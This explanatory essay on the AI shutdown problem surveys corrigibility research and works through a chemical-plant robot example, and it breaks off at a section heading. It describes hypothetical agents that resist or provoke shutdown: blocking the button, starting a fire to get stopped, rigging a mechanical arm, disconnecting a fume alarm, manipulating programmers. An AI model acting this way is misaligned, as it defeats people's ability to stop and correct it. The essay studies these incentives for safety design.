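# Does caring about what happens after shutdown give an AI agent a reason to resist or cause it?

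## What is the shutdown problem, and why should a stopped agent care what it leaves behind?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does its work well and that people can turn off whenever they choose. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) divides the task into three requirements. The agent should shut down when people press a shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The button stands for any channel through which people tell the agent to stop.

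Most software poses no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no notion that anyone could switch it off and no way to interfere. The problem arises with agents that know about the shutdown button and can disable the shutdown code, talk the operators out of pressing the button, or build further agents that have no button. Many goals give such an agent a reason to try, because a stopped agent usually gets less done. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thornley quotes, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on the agent fearing death. Saying that an agent "cares" about something means that it acts as though it ranked outcomes by that thing.

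People also want an agent that runs a building site or a chemical plant to leave it in decent order when it stops. The aftermath is the state of the world after the agent has stopped, so far as the agent's preferences rank it. An agent can leave a good aftermath on purpose only if it has preferences about what happens after its own shutdown. But the reason to resist shutdown arose in the first place from preferences about things that shutdown affects. It is not obvious whether preferences about the aftermath also give the agent a reason to resist, and the answer depends a good deal on the agent's design.

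### A model in three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the standard formal version of the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small model of the larger problem of making agents corrigible. They did not expect advanced agents to have literal shutdown buttons.

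In the model, the agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from a single observation, o. It then takes a second action, a2. A utility function, U(a1, o, a2), gives each complete course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones.

The agent plans backwards. At the last step it already knows a1 and o, so it takes whichever a2 scores highest. At the first step it does not yet know whether the press will come. It therefore works out what it would do in each case, and weights each resulting score by the probability of that observation given its first action:

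E[U ; a1] = Σ p(o ; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

Here the sum runs over the possible observations, and A2(a1, o) is the final action the agent would choose. This weighted average is the expected utility of a1. Suppose the agent thinks that, after a certain first action, there is a 0.8 probability that no one presses the button, with a result worth 10, and a 0.2 probability that someone does, with a result worth 5. The expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and the agent prefers this action to any with a lower expected utility. The probability of a press depends on a1, so the agent's first action can change how likely people are to stop it.

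Two scoring rules make up U. The normal utility, U_N, applies when nobody presses. It is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and Soares and colleagues treat it as untrusted. (Programmers who were certain of U_N would have little use for a button.) The shutdown utility, U_S, applies after a press. The design problem is to join the two so that the resulting agent meets at least five requirements, which in plain words are these:

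1. If people press the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to.
4. It has reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues U_N as well as it can.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates the same list of five almost unchanged, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third. Thorstad thinks that the usual arguments for the difficulty of stopping a catastrophic agent rest on large unstated assumptions, and does not assume that there is anything wrong with an agent encouraging people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This is already a disagreement about the aftermath, since such an agent would steer towards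 its own shutdown because of what would happen if it kept running.

### Why switching off is not enough

The simplest U_S depends only on the agent's last action, a2. It is high if a2 is a shutdown action and low otherwise. Soares and colleagues use this rule for their first results, and it works as long as the agent is a single machine that does nothing of lasting importance before the button press.

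Later in the paper, Soares and colleagues put the agent in charge of a construction project, where it has to write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that brings the machines safely to a halt when someone presses the shutdown button, or save itself a little work by leaving that feature out. When the button is pressed, the agent switches itself off. If shutting down scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the agent gets 1 whether or not it included the feature. But without the feature, the cranes keep moving, and nothing controlling them will respond to a command to stop. A rule that depends only on a2 has to treat both outcomes alike, because the difference between them comes from a1. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on the first action too once the agent is able to build things that can outlast it.

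Successor agents are a worse thing to leave behind than machinery such as cranes, because they may have plans of their own. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* raises the concern that an agent that simply followed its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed might create child agents that share the goal and resist shutdown, or might commit itself in some other way that makes it harder to change course afterwards. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count shutdown as having occurred only when the AI system and any agents it has created have stopped. They separate this from the agent's decision to obey, so an agent can obey the command and still fail to shut down because something it built earlier will not stop.

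So U_S should cover more than the off-switch, but what else it should cover depends on the agent's situation. If the agent runs on one computer and has hardly touched the outside world, it can save its state to disk and cut the power. Shutdown is harder if the agent is halfway through constructing a building. If it lets go of the machinery the moment the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days, which hardly counts as being shut down. And if it has to dispose of dangerous materials first, Soares and colleagues expect trouble from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. They assume a suitable U_S for the rest of their analysis and admit that the assumption is unrealistic.

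Designers can also make an agent care too much about being off. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent that wants only to be off and therefore builds a machine to turn all the matter in the universe into safeguards against its own accidental reactivation. Giving every outcome the same value doesn't help, because nothing would then determine what the agent does, and its internal processes might continue in some harmful direction. The entry's preferred alternative is an "abort" utility, which is harder to specify. It would have the agent safely wind up all its earlier plans, with little effect on anything else, and suspend itself with its log files intact.

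Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, splits the work into two tasks. The first is to find a utility function, U_S, whose best attainable result is a safe suspension, with no hidden copy left running to pursue the old goal. The second is to combine U_S with the normal utility function without giving the agent any reason to interfere with the switch. Soares and colleagues work on the second task. The aftermath belongs largely to the first task, but it also affects the second, because any value U_S places on the aftermath is included in the expected utilities that the second task has to balance.

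### Three kinds of concern

The building site runs together three things that an agent might value beyond its own shutdown, and they are worth pulling apart.

An agent may care that the world is in a safe state when it stops, with no load hanging from a crane and no open tank of solvent. The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) has a formal version, in which one can choose to count a state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly there.

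Carey and Everitt argue that what an agent would leave behind affects whether its overseer can reasonably shut it down. An agent could obey every command and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even an attentive overseer has reason not to switch it off if doing so would cause great damage. They therefore require the agent to be "cautious", meaning that the human's expected utility from shutting it down must never fall below zero, which marks a neutral level.

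A separate concern is that whatever the agent started should stop too. The fourth requirement and Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown both address this. It overlaps with safety at the moment of shutdown, but the two can conflict. If the agent left a program running on a rented server to order steel every Monday, the program endangers nobody when the shutdown button is pressed, but it keeps running. A pump that keeps a trench from flooding should not stop until the workers are out.

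The agent may also care about the long-run success of its original goal. If it was putting up a building, it may still prefer that the building get finished and stand for a century, whether or not it is there to help. In terms of the model, U_N still applies to what happens after the button is pressed. This is the most natural of the three concerns for a competent agent, because most jobs are about results that outlast the worker. It is also the most awkward, because people want a button in case U_N is wrong, and an agent that keeps serving U_N through what it leaves behind also perpetuates any mistake in U_N.

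What a successor should do can depend on which of these concerns the agent has. Suppose the agent has built a second agent to manage the site's pumps and then complete the building. If the first agent cares about leaving a safe state, the second should run until the trench is empty. If the first agent cares that everything it started halts, the second should stop when the first does, or soon after. If the first agent cares about the long-run success of its goal, the second should run until the roof is on, and preferably have no shutdown button.

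The concerns also differ in how much timing matters. A safely parked crane is worth much the same whether the agent parks it on Monday or Friday, but the building is further along on Friday. So whether caring about the aftermath gives the agent a reason to care *when* it stops depends on which of these it values, and a finding about one concern does not automatically apply to the others.

### Two questions about any design

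In the three-step model, people can press the button at only one moment, but an agent that works for months can stop at many different times. Describing these possibilities requires two more terms, trajectory and lottery. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length as the number of timesteps before shutdown. If an agent makes five paperclips at the first timestep and four at the second, then shuts down at the third, its trajectory is ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, which has length 2. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories, each with a probability estimated by the agent, such as ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1. If each paperclip is worth 1, the expected utility of this lottery is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

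The notation has no entry after "shutdown". Two trajectories could both be written ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ even if one leaves a factory locked with its machines off and the other leaves the machines running and the doors open. The agent can prefer one to the other only if someone adds a value for what happens after shutdown.

An agent is neutral about shutdown if it is unwilling to give up anything to make shutdown more likely, less likely, earlier or later. We should first ask whether a design keeps the agent neutral once the aftermath has a value, and then whether the agent's concern for the aftermath still shapes what it does before anyone presses the button. The second question matters because after the press it is often too late. By then the agent can choose only a2, and if the crane software has no stop function, there may be no a2 that supplies one. The agent needed to add it at the first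 step, spending some time or money while the press was only a possibility.

It is unclear how much an agent should give up to keep its successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues see a tension between their fourth and fifth requirements, since making successors stoppable takes time away from pursuing U_N. They do not think the agent should ensure this "at all costs" either, because it might then waste its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

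An agent breaks neutrality if it spends resources to make a shutdown more or less likely, but not if it spends them only to make a shutdown go well. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to ensure that a new agent it is building will be corrigible. The programmers notice, conclude that the first agent is trustworthy, and become less inclined to press the shutdown button. A test based only on the agent's effort and the change in the probability of shutdown would count this against the agent, even though it manipulated no one. An agent that skipped the work would pass the same test, even though it would leave behind a machine that nobody could stop.

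## How does valuing the aftermath give an ordinary agent a stake in the button?

Consider first an agent that has no special provision for the button and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose it is a robot building a chemical plant. The example and its numbers are made up so that different designs can be compared on the same case. The robot has four options. For each one, N is the value of everything that follows if work continues, and S is the value of the condition the site is left in if people stop the robot.

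| Option | N | S | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Secure the site first | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 + 4k |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Secure and invite a press | 8 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 + 7.2k |

Securing the site means draining the tanks and closing the valves, which takes time and lowers N from 10 to 9. Blocking the button lowers N by the same amount and does nothing for the site. The weight k sets how much a unit of S counts relative to a unit of N, so a robot with k = 0 does not care about the aftermath. If p is the chance of a press, expected utility is (1 − p) × N + p × k × S. For securing the site, that gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8k, or 4.5 + 4k.

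At k = 0 the robot blocks the button, because 8.1 is well above the 5 it expects from simply working. This is the textbook case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent receives no reward after it is off, the optimal agent declines to switch off whenever continuing has a strictly higher value.

As k rises, securing the site becomes worth more to the robot, and at k = 0.9 it is worth as much as blocking. Between 0.9 and about 1.16, the robot secures the site and leaves the button alone. Above 1.16, it secures the site and then tries to get itself stopped. At k = 1.5, for example, inviting a press is worth 11.6, while only securing the site is worth 10.5. So increasing concern for the aftermath first weakens the robot's motive to resist shutdown, and then gives it a motive to be shut down.

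The reason is clearest once the site is secure, when continued work is worth 9 to the robot and being stopped is worth 8k. Its stake in the button is then 9 − 8k, which falls to zero and then becomes negative as the robot cares more about the site.

Soares and colleagues think a robot that wants to be stopped is potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to press it. The plant robot could start a small fire well away from the tanks, which would alarm the staff but barely lower S.

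*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores deliberately creating a motive of this kind by making shutdown an AI's primary goal. A system clever enough to get past its safeguards would then use that ability to switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure. But an AI with that goal would want to be off whatever the state of the site, while the plant robot wants the button pressed because of what it will leave behind.

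### What happens when influence is cheap?

The range from 0.9 to 1.16 depends on how much it costs the robot to influence the button. Suppose that the site is already secure, and that the robot can lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, or raise it to 0.9, at a cost of c. The cost comes out of N, so the robot bears it only if work continues. Its three choices are then worth:

- leaving the button alone: 4.5 + 4k
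- blocking: 0.9 × (9 − c) + 0.8k
- inviting a press: 0.1 × (9 − c) + 7.2k

Leaving the button alone is best when k lies between 1.125 − 0.281c and 1.125 + 0.031c. At c = 1, this safe range runs from 0.84 to 1.16. The lower limit was 0.9 in the table because blocking there also saved the robot the effort of securing the site. At c = 0.1, the range shrinks to 1.097 to 1.128. At c = 0, it is the single point k = 1.125, where the state the robot leaves and the work it would have done are worth the same.

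The loss a robot takes by interfering with the button mainly deters it from blocking the button. A robot that does so will probably go on working and suffer the loss, whereas one that invites a press will probably be stopped before the loss matters.

A robot with k = 1, which counts the site and the work equally, would give up as much as 0.44 to block the button. That could be much more than it needs to give up if it can influence its operators with a reassuring line in the daily progress report. The calculation also favors the robot by assuming that the site is already secure. If the robot could rule out a press without giving anything up, it would do better not to secure the site. At k = 1.125, it would get 10 that way and 9 by securing the site, because the state of the site matters to it only if someone might press the button.

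### Rewarding shutdown too little or too much

The two limits are special cases of the first two theorems in the paper by Soares and colleagues. They give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press, and then consider an action that costs something in terms of normal utility but makes a press less likely. Theorem 1 states that if the reward is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers this action to doing nothing about the button. The threshold is

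ζ = v − (q / δ) × χ

Here v is the value of continued work after the manipulation, χ is the value lost to the manipulation, q is the chance that the button would stay unpressed without it, and δ is how much the manipulation adds to that chance. For the secured plant, v = 9 − c, χ = c, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, so the threshold is 9 − 2.25c. The robot's reward for being stopped is 8k, so dividing the threshold by 8 gives the lower limit above. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the agent gives up value to make a press more likely if the reward is too high. Its threshold for the plant is 9 + 0.25c, which gives the upper limit in the same way.

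The size of the reward would make no difference if the agent only ever chose among ways of shutting down, because multiplying every number in a utility function by ten leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged. The size matters, and has a right value, once the agent has to compare being shut down with carrying on. Soares and colleagues set the reward equal to the highest normal utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. They add that a rough match may be enough if manipulation would lose the agent a lot of utility, but the match has to get closer as that loss shrinks.

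In the plant, that rule would give the robot 10 for any shutdown. Working would then be worth 10, inviting a press 9.8, securing the site 9.5 and blocking the button 9.1, so the robot would work and leave the button alone. The fixed reward keeps it neutral by taking the aftermath out of its calculations, which is also why it leaves the tanks full.

Even if the designers find a weight that balances the two outcomes, the balance won't last, because a weight fixed in advance can't adjust when the value of continued work changes. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between normal operation and shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now do far more by continuing to operate, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. Similarly, if the plant robot has the balanced weight of 1.125 and a fall in the price of steel raises the value of continued work on the secured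 site from 9 to 12, the robot will sacrifice up to 1.33 to block the button. If bad news cuts the value to 6 instead, the robot would sacrifice everything the remaining work is worth to raise the chance of a press to 0.9.

### Agents that take sides

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley reaches similar conclusions for a wider class of agents. In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The case of the plant robot with a secured site and c = 0 fits this setting.

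Thornley proves that an agent that prefers what happens if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and that an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The proof assumes six things about the agent. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. It thinks at least one step ahead. It doesn't mind, in itself, having tried to influence the button. It doesn't care if probability shifts between prospects it ranks equally. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. And it prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects. Most of these conditions are hard to give up in an agent that is supposed to be useful.

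The proof applies whatever the agent's reason for preferring one case to the other. A robot that wants to keep going because it likes building will try to prevent the press, and so will one that wants to keep going because the tanks are still full. Caring about the aftermath can change whether an agent tries to prevent or cause the press. It will try to do neither only if it values the two cases exactly equally.

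The Second Theorem shows that an ordinary agent will rarely be indifferent about when it stops. The theorem assumes that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent (completeness), along with the conditions about other options and consistent ranking. If such an agent is indifferent between two prospects, anything it prefers to the first it also prefers to the second. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it stops, and therefore a reason to interfere.

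The same thing happens if the plant robot distinguishes six conditions of the site and six stages of the building. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, describes the conflict in terms of what an agent will spend effort on. We want the robot to spend effort on turning a half-built plant into a finished one. We also want it to spend none on swapping either of those for being stopped with the site secure, or on swapping back. But if it prefers the finished plant to the half-built one, it can't be indifferent between the secured site and each of them. The essay concludes that the robot's preferences must be incomplete, and Thornley also looks for a way around the theorems by giving up completeness.

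The First Theorem leaves out what an agent must give up to influence the button. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that having to give something up may not deter agents. A useful agent has to be patient enough to accept less now for more later, and the theorem shows that such an agent will in some cases also accept less now to change whether it is shut down later. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up those 50 facts to avoid being shut down before the second step.

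Thornley thinks making agents impatient is a promising remedy, though it makes them less useful. If a robot should care about the aftermath, impatience also gives it less reason to secure a site, because doing so means giving up work now for a benefit that comes after it has stopped.

Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which in the plant means raising c. If the dislike were worth 4 units of N, the lower limit of the safe range would fall to zero, and a robot with a secured site would have no reason to block, however little it cared about the aftermath. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in such training. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks it met in training, and not others such as building a decoy button. Or its dislike might be strong enough to prevent interference in training, but not when the agent had much more to gain.

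Another approach is to reward the agent for following the instruction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a robot that should never block a shutdown when people want it off and never cause one when they want it on. They also require that its preferences about being off and about its tasks not depend on each other. They prove that this is possible only if the value of being off depends on the instruction, for example through a bonus for being off when told to stop and an equal bonus for staying on otherwise. The bonus has to outweigh anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. Those gains add up over many tasks, so no fixed bonus is always big enough, and they therefore rank obedience above any amount of task value.

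The plant robot fails the independence requirement because how much it wants the tanks drained depends on whether it is about to be stopped. Benavoli and colleagues leave what happens after shutdown to the robot's surroundings, as when a qualified pilot takes over after someone switches off an autopilot. Their robot also takes the instruction as given, while the plant robot can influence whether it comes.

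### Would a real agent resist?

Thorstad questions what Thornley's proof shows about dangerous cases, but does not challenge the proof itself. Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it until he is told to drop it, and then he prefers to drop it. According to Thorstad, the First Theorem describes the preferences an agent has when nobody has told it what to do, whereas people trying to stop a catastrophe will have *asked* the agent to shut down.

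A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may end badly, so the agent should lower its estimate of what continued work is worth. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind having defied the request, which violates the condition that it doesn't mind having tried to influence the button. Thorstad argues that getting from the theorem to catastrophe requires assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Those assumptions need their own defence. Thornley's point that full alignment is difficult doesn't provide one, because an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop when they urgently tell it to.

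In the plant example so far, presses have been unrelated to whether the work was going well. Suppose instead that people press mainly when something is wrong, and that in those cases continued work is worth only 4 to the robot. Blocking is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.1 instead of 8.1, and the robot stops blocking at k = 0.4 instead of 0.9. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows more generally that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. To want to keep the switch, the robot has to be unsure what is valuable and treat the human's actions as evidence.

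So Thorstad's objection widens the safe range only at the lower end. Values above 1.16 remain unsafe because the robot still invites a press there, getting itself stopped when the work is going well and nobody would otherwise have pressed the button. Thorstad tolerates agents that seek their own shutdown only if they are heading for catastrophe, which excludes a robot whose plant is being built as planned.

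The improvement at the lower end also depends on the robot taking the press as evidence that its work is worth less by its own standards. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose makers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they would still expect it to resist if people tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. People's objections give this agent no reason to think that the drugs don't work. A plant robot with a mistaken N is in the same position. If it puts no value on clean air, a press from someone worried about fumes doesn't lower its estimate of what the work is worth, and it goes back to blocking at any k below 0.9.

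## Does utility indifference stay neutral when the aftermath has value?

A fixed reward for being shut down stops matching what the agent would lose as soon as its prospects change. Utility indifference replaces the reward with a correction that the agent keeps up to date, so that being shut down is always worth exactly as much to it as not being shut down. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up if it turns against people. A very clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it counted being blown up as no worse than succeeding, it would have no reason to do this. It might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

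To build such an AI, Armstrong picks a chance event and arranges for one of its two outcomes to set off the explosives. The next step is to group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. If U(E1) is the average utility of the worlds in a group where the explosive outcome occurs, and U(E0) is the average for the rest of the group, then every world with the explosive outcome gets a new utility:

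v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Each history has its own correction, which solves the problem with a fixed weight. If cheaper steel raises the value of the plant robot's work to 12, being stopped is also worth 12. The correction doesn't change the difference in value between two worlds in the same group where the explosives go off, so the AI can still prefer one aftermath to the other.

Armstrong wanted the chance event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. A person's decision to press a button is different, because it responds to what the agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. They use a concert robot to show what can go wrong with other events. At the door it gives wristbands to guests old enough to drink,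 and later it serves drinks at the bar. If the robot is rewarded for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it gives wristbands to everyone, including teenagers, because human staff check only one guest in a hundred.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is to base the reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. The same remedy would make a shutdown button useless, because the agent would respond to whether people *would* have pressed it under some default policy and ignore whether they actually did. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method doesn't suit cases where people want real control.

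### How the correction cancels the aftermath

Soares and colleagues adapted utility indifference to their three-step model. They define the agent's utility as

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a1) if somebody does

where the correction depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | unpressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The first term is the average normal utility over only those cases where the agent takes a1 and nobody presses. It compensates the agent for the work it loses when people stop it. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, so the agent can't gain by causing one.

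Now let p be the probability of a press after a1. The expected utility of a1 is

(1 − p) × E[U_N | unpressed; a1] + p × (E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1))

If we write out f(a1), the two U_S terms in the second bracket cancel and leave E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. The pressed and unpressed cases are then worth the same, and the sum becomes

E[U ; a1] = E[U_N | unpressed; a1]

Both p and U_S have dropped out. The agent therefore gains nothing from a change in p alone, and before the press it also gains nothing from a better aftermath. This holds whether U_S assigns value to a safe site, the halting of everything the agent started, or the long-run success of its original goal.

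For the plant robot, U_N is the column N from the earlier table and U_S is k × S. With k = 1, the numbers are:

| Option | N | Value of the aftermath | Correction | Total after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Secure the site first | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Secure and invite a press | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

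The robot chooses to work. Raising k changes only the two middle columns. At k = 1.5, a secured site is worth 12 after a press, but the correction becomes −3, so the total is still 9. So for every k, the robot leaves the tanks full and neither blocks the button nor invites a press. An ordinary robot with k = 1 would secure the site.

The agent's concern for the aftermath affects its choices again once somebody has pressed the button. The correction is the same whatever the agent does at its last step, so it can't affect that choice, and the agent takes the final action that U_S ranks highest (Theorem 3 in the paper by Soares and colleagues). This result also keeps the definition from being circular, since f(a1) depends on what the agent will do after a press. If the plant robot still has time to close a few valves after the press, it will close them, but it will do nothing beforehand to make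 sure that it has the time or that the valves still work.

Before the press, the agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5), though it doesn't actually hold that belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin bet. Someone who is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who gets the same reward on heads whatever they bet, because the bet then matters only if the coin lands tails.

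### What will the agent pay for a safe aftermath?

The agent will not give up any normal utility to improve the outcome under U_S. Theorem 6 compares two possible first actions. One is better by ε in normal utility if nobody presses the button, and the other is better by δ in U_S if somebody does. The agent takes the one with more normal utility, however small ε is and however large δ is.

On the building site, suppose that adding a stop function to the crane software would lower the agent's normal utility by 0.01, and that U_S is 1,000 points lower if the cranes keep swinging after a press than if they halt. The agent leaves the function out. If people then press the button, U_S is 1,000 lower, but the correction subtracts 1,000 less, and the compensation for lost work is 0.01 higher. The agent ends up 0.01 better off even if people stop it and the cranes keep swinging.

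A harsher U_S therefore can't fix the problem. If including the stop function didn't reduce U_N at all, the agent would be indifferent about including it, and the 1,000 points would not change that. Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to the requirement that the agent pursue U_N exactly as well as it can until somebody presses the button. An agent that cares only about U_N would take the extra 0.01, so an agent that has to match it must take it too. They add that another version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

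### A coin and a mechanical arm

The average E[U_N | unpressed; a1] excludes every case in which someone presses the button, so an agent can raise it by making sure the button is pressed in the bad cases.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, the toss is unrelated to the button, and the average value over the cases where the button stays unpressed is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises that average to 10, so the agent builds the arm. It would do so even if building the arm reduced the value of heads from 10 to 6, since 6 is still more than 5.

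The report calls this managing the news, and it clearly breaches neutrality. This doesn't contradict the claim that the agent won't sacrifice anything to change the probability of a press, because that claim measures sacrifice by the average over unpressed cases, and the arm raises that average.

The incentive comes entirely from U_N. The calculation gives 5 and 10 whatever U_S is, so even an agent that put no value on the aftermath would have the incentive. But the correction also prevents concern for the aftermath from restraining the agent. Suppose U_S assigns −1,000 to being stopped at that moment, perhaps because a load is hanging from a crane. An ordinary agent would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495 from building the arm, and would not build it. The indifferent agent gets a correction of 1,010 after a press, so it still values the arm at 10 and builds it.

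Even if the good result had one chance in a thousand instead of one in two, the agent would still value the plan at 10, as long as it could get itself stopped in the other 999 cases. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might do harm whenever the good result didn't happen, to get itself stopped.

The agent also has a reason to *prevent* presses that would follow good news, which makes a mistake in U_N dangerous. Suppose again that the plant robot puts no value on clean air. Half of the batches run hot, which produces fumes but raises the yield. A hot batch is worth 12 and a cool one 8. When an alarm detects fumes, the staff press the button, so the robot averages only over cool batches and gets 8. If it disconnects the alarm, so that any remaining presses are unrelated to the batch, the average rises to 10. The robot would give up almost 2 points to disconnect the alarm, however much value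 U_S places on a safe site. Soares and colleagues worry about a larger-scale version, in which an agent modifies its programmers so that they no longer shut it down after what U_N counts as very good news.

Thorstad's requirements on shutdown apply only in specified circumstances, and none forbids causing a shutdown request, so the arm might be acceptable by that standard. Disconnecting the alarm would not be acceptable if fumes are among the dangers the button is meant for.

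Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might cure this habit, and they expected the neglect of the aftermath to be harder to fix.

### When should the agent work out its compensation?

The coin example depends on the agent calculating its compensation as of its first action, before the coin has landed. A press after tails therefore compensates the agent as though the coin had come up heads.

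*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers two other ways of setting the compensation. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system tries to learn a human's values from that human. In Carey's examples, the programmers have a 10 percent chance of giving the system a reward function with a sign error. Half of these errors are disastrous and the human loses 50, or 2.5 averaged over all cases, which is more than the system could ever earn. A working shutdown button would turn this into an expected gain of 0.9, but the system can take a route that avoids the place where the human can use it.

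If the system gets its compensation once it has reached that place, equal to what it would expect to earn from there, the button itself doesn't make it worse off. But it still compares the two routes. It goes past the button, where the human can stop it, if the detour would leave it even slightly worse off, and takes the detour if that would leave it slightly better off. Carey thinks that a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. The plant robot has the same weakness. If it could sell the button's cable, so that blocking was worth 10.1 instead of 9, it would block. It still wouldn't give up anything to avoid shutdown, so it would count as neutral by the definition used here.

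Carey's other version sets the compensation equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown, including any gain from the detour. The two routes are then worth the same, but so are many other choices, so nothing determines what the system does. Letting the human decide whenever there is a tie would make the system defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and it would lose most of the autonomy that made it useful.

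*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) also sets the compensation at the moment of the press, and tests the result in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gains 2 utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people press a button to stop petrol car production, and from then on the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. The agent can spend a tenth of its output on lobbying people to press earlier or later. It lobbied for delay when there was no compensation, but never lobbied once Holtman's compensation was added, at any of five levels of lobbying power.

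Holtman also simulated a version in which the agent builds the arm without using any resources, then takes a gamble that doubles its output for one step if it wins and reduces it to nothing if it loses. An agent with a correction modelled on the one by Soares and colleagues gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's agent gambled only when the odds were at least even, because a losing agent has already lost the cars when the button is pressed, and the compensation covers only what would have followed. But it ignores that the arm will press the button, so it still builds the arm when the odds are good. Holtman addresses this by making sure that building an arm takes resources and that the agent can take the same gamble without one.

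The older correction had another problem in the simulator. The agent could predict a press with certainty, which left no unpressed cases to average over. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that certainty about the event would mean dividing zero by zero.

### What still doesn't cancel

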